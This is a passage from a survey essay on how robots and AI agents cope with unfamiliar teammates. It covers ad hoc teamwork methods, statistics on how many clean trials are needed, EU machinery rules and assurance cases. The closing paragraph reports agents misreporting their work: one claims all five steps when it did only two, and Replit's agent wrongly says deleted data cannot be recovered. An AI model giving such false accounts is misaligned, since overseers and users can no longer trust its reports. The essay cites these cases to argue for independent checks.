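*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how well people can judge an update to an agent. In the study's game, an agent collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Each of 280 people corrected the agent's moves over five rounds. After each round, the program selected a new version of the agent to match the corrections. One group received the new version automatically. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep.

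The choice of demonstration mattered most when the new version was worse overall. People who saw both versions replay the board they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the board was chosen to make the two versions' scores differ as much as possible, people were right 72.7% of the time. All of them had read beforehand that updates could do harm. Yet people rated replays of the corrected board higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who asks users which explanation they prefer could pick the less useful one.

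The program needed the game's scoring rule to choose the most revealing board, and it could have used that rule to reject the harmful updates itself. Outside a game, nobody has a complete rule for what a person wants. A designer could instead look for situations where the two versions act most differently and let people judge which behaviour is better. For the guided vehicle, comparing the old and new maps would have shown the newly opened area at once.

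### When partners come and go

Most research on ad hoc teamwork puts a single trained agent with unfamiliar teammates. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, consider teams in which the number of trained agents varies, which a warehouse is more likely to face. For example, if lifting a box takes three robots, one or two may come from company A and the rest from company B. Company A can train its own robots together, but it doesn't know how many of them will be on the team or how the others will behave.

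Training a single robot to work with strangers and installing copies of its program in the other robots can fail. Wang, Rahman and colleagues show why with a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1 and win only if exactly one of them chooses 1. Three robots would face a similar problem if exactly one of them had to fetch a pallet and they couldn't communicate. Suppose each stranger has a one-in-three chance of going.

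With two strangers, the team is equally likely to succeed whether company A's robot goes or stays. If the robot goes, both strangers must stay, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it stays, exactly one stranger must go, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Training could therefore leave the robot with any habit, including always going, and a team with two copies that always go would always fail.

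Two identical copies that choose independently do best when each goes one time in three, and the team again succeeds 4/9 of the time. If company A instead assigns one robot to go and the other to stay, the team succeeds whenever the stranger stays, which is 2/3 of the time. The best design for a single robot among strangers can therefore be a poor design for a group of robots.

The researchers' method, POAM, trains a group for such mixed teams:

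1. For each practice game, the program draws a random number of its own agents and fills the remaining places with agents from other training methods.
2. Each agent converts what it has seen and done so far into a short list of numbers that represents its teammates. It learns to do this by using the list to predict what the teammates observe and do.
3. The agent chooses its action from its current observation and this list. All the agents in the group share one network.
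4. A second network, which judges how well the game is going, learns from the strangers' play as well as the group's own.

The researchers compared POAM with several alternatives in a predator-prey chase and four battles from *StarCraft*. POAM ended with the highest scores in three of the five games. In the other two, a version that didn't model its teammates eventually did about as well. Copies of a single agent trained with unfamiliar teammates did well in only some of the games.

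Both POAM and the version without the partner model did worse with new teammates than with those from training, though POAM kept a clear advantage in three games. The new teammates were trained with the same five methods from different random starting points, so they were much more like the original teammates than a person would be. The team also stayed the same throughout each game. The results therefore apply better to a warehouse that assembles a new team for each job than to one where a partner might leave halfway through a lift.

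### When the task changes

A robot that has learned to unload trucks with one crew may later have to pack boxes with the same crew, or unload trucks with another. If it learned a separate strategy for each combination of task and crew, five tasks and six crews would require 30 strategies. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (Ribeiro, 2025) presents TEAMSTER, a method that learns separate models of the task and the team, then plans with both. With this method, the robot would need 11 models, five for the tasks and six for the crews.

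In Nigam's formal model, a new crew changes the partners' policies, π, so the robot can still use what it has learned about how boxes stack. A new task may change the reward or how the world responds, P, but the robot may still recognise its partners.

The two are not completely separate, because the same person behaves differently when packing and when unloading. A robot's model of their movements in one task may therefore be wrong for the other. Knowledge such as the list of abilities that Tisnikar and colleagues' robot reuses across chores carries over best.

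A robot can also start with knowledge that people have written down. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, combine such knowledge with learned predictions in a simulated home, where agents help a person with chores such as making breakfast. Some written rules describe what is possible, for example that an agent can't take eggs from a closed fridge. Others are defaults that the agent can give up. If a book isn't in its usual place, the agent concludes that someone has moved it.

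The agent predicts its partners' behaviour using small decision trees based on a few facts, such as what the person is holding and what they did last. The first trees needed only 1,000 examples of behaviour. If predictions keep failing, the agent revises the trees or switches to others. It also uses a language model to predict which chore is likely to come next, and checks that prediction against its own knowledge before using it. An agent making breakfast might then take out the ingredients for lunch while the fridge is open.

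An agent that predicts which steps a person will take can leave those steps to them. In one household example, this shortened the agent's plan from 34 steps to 28. But the shorter plan depends more on the prediction being right. If the agent leaves the stove for the person to switch off and the person goes out without doing so, the stove stays on. The agent should therefore check that the person has completed any step that matters for safety.

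### What people need in order to adapt

Nols, Ulfert and Gevers (2026) propose in *Old Theories, New Teams* that four conditions govern how teams of people and autonomous agents adapt when the dependencies between them shift: predictability, observability, directability and plannability. The first three also appear in earlier work on human-machine teams by Klein, Bradshaw and their colleagues. I take plannability to mean that partners can work out together who will do what next.

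The guided vehicle may have met none of the four conditions. Its behaviour no longer matched past experience, and the worker probably had no way to see that the area's status had changed. Nobody seems to have planned where she should stand under the new arrangement, and the emergency stop didn't work when her coworker tried it. The theory offers propositions for researchers to test, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that meeting the conditions prevents injuries.

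### Detecting a change and recovering from it

Some changes come without notice, such as a colleague starting to tire. A machine can detect them by tracking how often its predictions fail, as confidence-aware robots do. Suppose a robot normally predicts its partner's next action correctly 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time after an important change. Each wrong prediction then raises the odds of such a change eightfold (0.40/0.05), and each correct one multiplies them by about 0.63 (0.60/0.95).

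If the robot initially puts the chance of a change at one in 1,000, it will need about 12 observations on average to consider a change more likely than not. About five of its predictions will have been wrong by then. It can react sooner by slowing down once the probability reaches 5%, which takes only two wrong predictions in a row. When nothing has changed, any two consecutive predictions have only a one in 400 chance of both being wrong, so the robot will rarely slow down unnecessarily.

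People shouldn't have to discover a software update this way, because whoever installs it can announce it. The announcement should show the people whose work is affected how the machine's behaviour has changed. Announcing every change to everyone would be easier but would risk the alert fatigue that *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes.

A notice on a board doesn't create common ground, because the sender can't rely on everyone having read it. The site could have kept the vehicle out of the area until everyone who worked there had confirmed the change and agreed on a new place to stand. Until then, the vehicle would have taken a longer route, which is much less serious than a broken hip.

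After an update, the machine should also move more slowly and keep further away from people until they and the machine can predict each other as well as before. The machine can measure its own prediction errors, but it can't directly observe what people expect of it. The length of this cautious period should depend on each person's experience with the new version, because a fixed period of two weeks would miss a worker who returns from holiday in the third. Someone should also test the emergency stop before the period begins.

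## How could anyone show that an agent is safe with strangers?

Someone has to judge whether a machine is safe enough before ending the cautious period after an update, or before letting a new robot into a public corridor. Trials with people or simulated partners can provide evidence, but most produce an average score, which reveals little about rare injuries.

### Drawing teams at random

Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents works better with strangers. The tester needs a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, a minimum acceptable score and a pool of possible partners, and repeats these steps:

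1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team of two or more from the pool that can be expected to reach the minimum score.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place, run the task and add the score to that agent's total.
5. Do the same with the second agent, keeping the task and the other partners the same.

The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool and those tasks. Because each team could do the task before the swap, the newcomer probably contributed to any poor result. The agents may know what kinds of partner the pool contains, for example that none moves faster than 2 metres per second, but not which partners they will get.

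The procedure only ranks the two agents, so the higher-ranked one may still be dangerous. It also leaves out anyone who could not do the task adequately with any team, such as a driver too drunk to react, even though an autonomous car has to be safe around such drivers.

Counting injuries in the score does not solve the problem. Suppose the first agent earns 21 points per task but injures someone once in 1,000 tasks on average, and each injury deducts 5,000 points. The second earns 20 points per task and never injures anyone. Over many tasks, the first agent averages about 16 points. But in a test of 100 tasks, there is a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that it injures no one and scores higher than the second.

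### Testing unusual situations on purpose

Testers can check for problems they anticipate instead of waiting for them to happen. Programmers do this with short tests for unusual inputs, and Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, applied the idea to *Overcooked*. They chose situations in which any person could see what the agent should do. Some tests put the agent in an unusual situation, such as one where a finished soup had been left on a counter. In others, the partner insisted on carrying a soup through the spot where the agent stood, so the agent had to move. The hardest tests required memory, because the agent had to notice that its partner had stopped moving altogether and take over the partner's jobs.

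None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program, which the researchers used to check that the tests were reasonable, scored between 75% and 95% on the three kinds of test.

Test results often did not match average rewards. When agents started their practice games from situations in recorded human games, they generally did better on the tests, but their average reward with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at the reward would have had no reason to keep this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

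These results describe agents from 2021. The later studies of FCP, GAMMA, CEC and CECP judged agents by scores, ratings and collisions, so they do not show whether newer agents would pass. The nearest later evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues, who used a scripted cook. HSP and FCP ignored the cook's offers every time.

A perfect score would not prove that an agent is safe, because the tests include only what their designers thought of. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with no single right answer, such as whether to fetch an onion or a dish when the partner's hands are empty. They suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. This would not be enough for strangers meeting in a corridor, since left and right are both reasonable and whether they collide depends on what both of them choose. A useful test would have to check what the agent does after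 the other person has started to move.

### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

In red teaming, one group looks for ways a plan could fail so that another can improve it. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, turned this into a procedure for robots. A program lists what could happen if the robot took each possible action in each situation it knows about. It then flags assumptions behind those actions that may not hold, such as that the robot can always reach the position an action requires. Finally, it looks for gaps in the robot's description of its surroundings. The other side adds the missing hazards and precautions, and the process repeats.

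The researchers tested the results on 400 planning problems in eight imagined settings. The robot's planner found a safe plan in 350 of them, or 87.5%. The rate ranged from 64% in a nuclear attack scenario to 100% for household assembly and repairs. Two real robots then chose the right precaution, such as abandoning a task when a person entered the workspace, in 10 of 12 trials. The other two trials failed because changes in lighting affected how the robot recognised colours, so it did not detect the hazard.

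This is evidence that the procedure can uncover useful precautions, but the search was narrow. ChatGPT proposed the changes, one of the researchers narrowed them to between two and five at each step, and no independent experts took part. In a Mars setting, the suggestions began to repeat after about six rounds. The team had run out of ideas by then, but there may have been hazards it would never have thought of. A factory could invite a maintenance technician and a temporary worker to take part, since they may know the shortcuts people take when a machine jams.

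### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of an injury and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an injury is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

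| Clean record | Highest rate still open |
|---|---|
| 7 trials | 35% |
| 40 sessions | 7% |
| 300 sessions | 1% |
| 3,000 sessions | 0.1% |
| 3 million hours | 1 per million hours |

One robot in the red-teaming study succeeded in all seven of its trials, so the first row applies to it. The three million hours in the last row would take 1,000 robots about 18 months if each worked 2,000 hours a year. One injury during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the developer changes the software every month, no version will complete three million hours unless more than 4,000 robots run around the clock.

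Testing a machine that will meet strangers requires many different people as well as many hours. Suppose a robot is dangerous to one person in 100, perhaps because it misreads an unusual way of walking. A group of 40 testers has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of including nobody like this, and more hours with the same 40 will not change that. Ruling out such a problem with 95% confidence requires about 300 people, chosen at random from everyone the robot might meet. Several of the *Overcooked* studies had only 40 participants, which can be enough to compare average scores but not to exclude a rare failure.

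Even a large trial may not represent later use. Knott and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour once an agent is in use, so its partners then act slightly differently from those in the trial.

### What simulation, near misses and staged deployment add

A simulator can run far more encounters than a trial with people, and can make rare events common. If a child runs in front of a robot once in 10,000 encounters, a tester can start 3,000 simulated runs at that moment. If none causes an injury, the injury rate for such events is probably below 0.1%, or less than one injury from this cause in 10 million encounters.

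That conclusion depends on the estimate of how often children run out and on whether simulated children run like real ones. It also applies only to behaviour the simulator can produce. If 1% of real encounters involve behaviour the simulator leaves out, the overall injury rate could be as high as 1% even if the agent injures no one in simulation. A simulated failure is therefore more informative than a simulated success, provided that the same failure could happen in reality.

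Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers test an AI system in three tiers: first alone, then with simulated people, and finally, before important deployments, with real participants. They warn that simulated people based on language models probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, biased thinking and the variety of real users, so developers should use them only for early screening.

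The proposal itself has not been tested. For a first trial, the researchers suggest giving software developers real faults to fix, some working alone and others with an AI system, and measuring how often developers correctly accept or reject its suggestions. This could reveal overreliance, but a study of ordinary faults would be unlikely to detect an agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks.

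Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so they provide information sooner. Suppose robots have 20 near misses in 100,000 hours and one near miss in 1,000 ends in an injury. The estimated injury rate is then 0.2 per million hours. If the true ratio is one in 50, the rate is 4 per million. Nobody can measure the ratio without enough injuries, and it may differ between machines. A robot whose sensors cannot detect people inside its enclosure may have no near misses until it hits someone there. People also prevent near misses by stepping aside early, which strangers may not know to do.

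Staged deployment limits the harm while evidence accumulates. A robot might start at low speed among a few trained adults, then move faster, and later meet the public. Using evidence from one stage to justify the next assumes that the two are similar, but the stages differ in the ways most likely to introduce new dangers. A safety record with trained adults provides little evidence about children, and doubling the speed leaves everyone less time to react.

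The stages also expose people to risk. If the true injury rate is one per 10,000 hours, a first stage of 30,000 hours will cause three injuries on average. Before that stage begins, the operator should therefore decide which events will halt the expansion, because there is less pressure then to explain them away.

### What the rules require

Laws and standards mostly require manufacturers to control known hazards and document how they did it, which doesn't take three million hours. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and then remove or reduce them.

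Several of its requirements address failures like those in earlier sections. An operator must be able to make sure from every control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts and leave people time to get out or stop it from starting. The worker who died in December 2024 was in the United States, where this law doesn't apply, but a machine that met either of the first two conditions would probably not have restarted with him inside.

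Machines that have some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves must stay within their defined task and space. Where relevant, they must also respond appropriately to people and tell operators what they are going to do and why. "Operators" means people who install, run, maintain, clean or move the machine, so the duty to explain does not cover a passer-by in a corridor. The required risk assessment includes interactions between machines that someone has arranged to work as a whole. Two robots from different companies that happen to meet have not been arranged in this way.

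Manufacturers must also make changes to safety software traceable for five years, and make it possible to record the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year. Such records could help investigators after an accident like the one with the guided vehicle, but they would not have warned the worker.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A robot that learns how to move but relies on a conventional safety filter appears to fall outside that category, because the learned part has no safety function.

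*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the law in July but left the January date unchanged. Under it, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These requirements must reflect those in the EU's AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

The 2025 industrial robot standards are more specific about testing. The second part of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) has a chapter on verifying and validating guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the limits on contact with the body. Only a complete application can count as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless when it carries a box of tissues and dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the "reduced speed" function must limit a robot to 250 millimetres per second.

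A tester can check such limits with instruments, and the limits protect a newcomer as well as a familiar colleague. But the standards assume that the people nearby are working adults, and a force limit for an adult's hand may be wrong for a child's.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts on 7 September, so manufacturers who follow these standards can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the old directive. That listing expires with the directive on 20 January 2027. The Commission has to list the standards under the new Regulation to give manufacturers the same presumption there.

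The NTSB (2026) made the most recent proposals for partial driving automation in the United States, in letters sent on 14 April after the BlueCruise investigation. Besides better driver monitoring, it wants new cars to record when the automation was available, when it was active or would not activate, what alerts it gave and which systems had faults. Investigators could then reconstruct more of what the driver and the car each did. These are recommendations, so the regulator and Ford can decline them.

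In the letters, the NTSB also closed an older recommendation that manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems switched on. It judged the response unacceptable and replaced the recommendation, but none of the six new ones covers mileage. Without mileage, better crash records would not be enough to calculate a crash rate.

None of these laws, standards and recommendations describes a trial like the one Stone and colleagues proposed, with partners drawn from a varied pool. They protect strangers mainly through barriers, limits and warnings that should work for anyone, and do not establish whether the machine can coordinate with a stranger.

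### Combining the evidence

Since no single test is enough, *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling agents' errors the way safety engineers handle human error, by accepting that errors will happen and designing the surrounding system to contain them. An assurance case then sets out a safety claim, the evidence for it and why that evidence is sufficient. The paper proposes this approach for agents based on generative AI and does not test it.

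An assurance case can make a strict target easier to check by dividing it into parts. Suppose a robot seriously misjudges a person once in 100 hours, and its separate stopping system fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. Misjudgements are common enough to count, and a laboratory can test the stopping system with 30,000 staged approaches instead of observing the robot for three million hours.

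The calculation is weak because it assumes that the prediction software and the stopping system fail independently. A person in dark clothing may be hard for both the software and the stopping sensor to detect. If the stopping system fails in one of every 100 cases that the software misjudges, the combined rate is 100 times higher than the calculated rate. The staged approaches therefore have to concentrate on the people and situations that the software gets wrong.

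Evidence about a software agent also has to come from outside the agent. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that performs only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five. Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. An assurance case for such an agent should rely on independent logs and on tests in which someone restores a deleted database.
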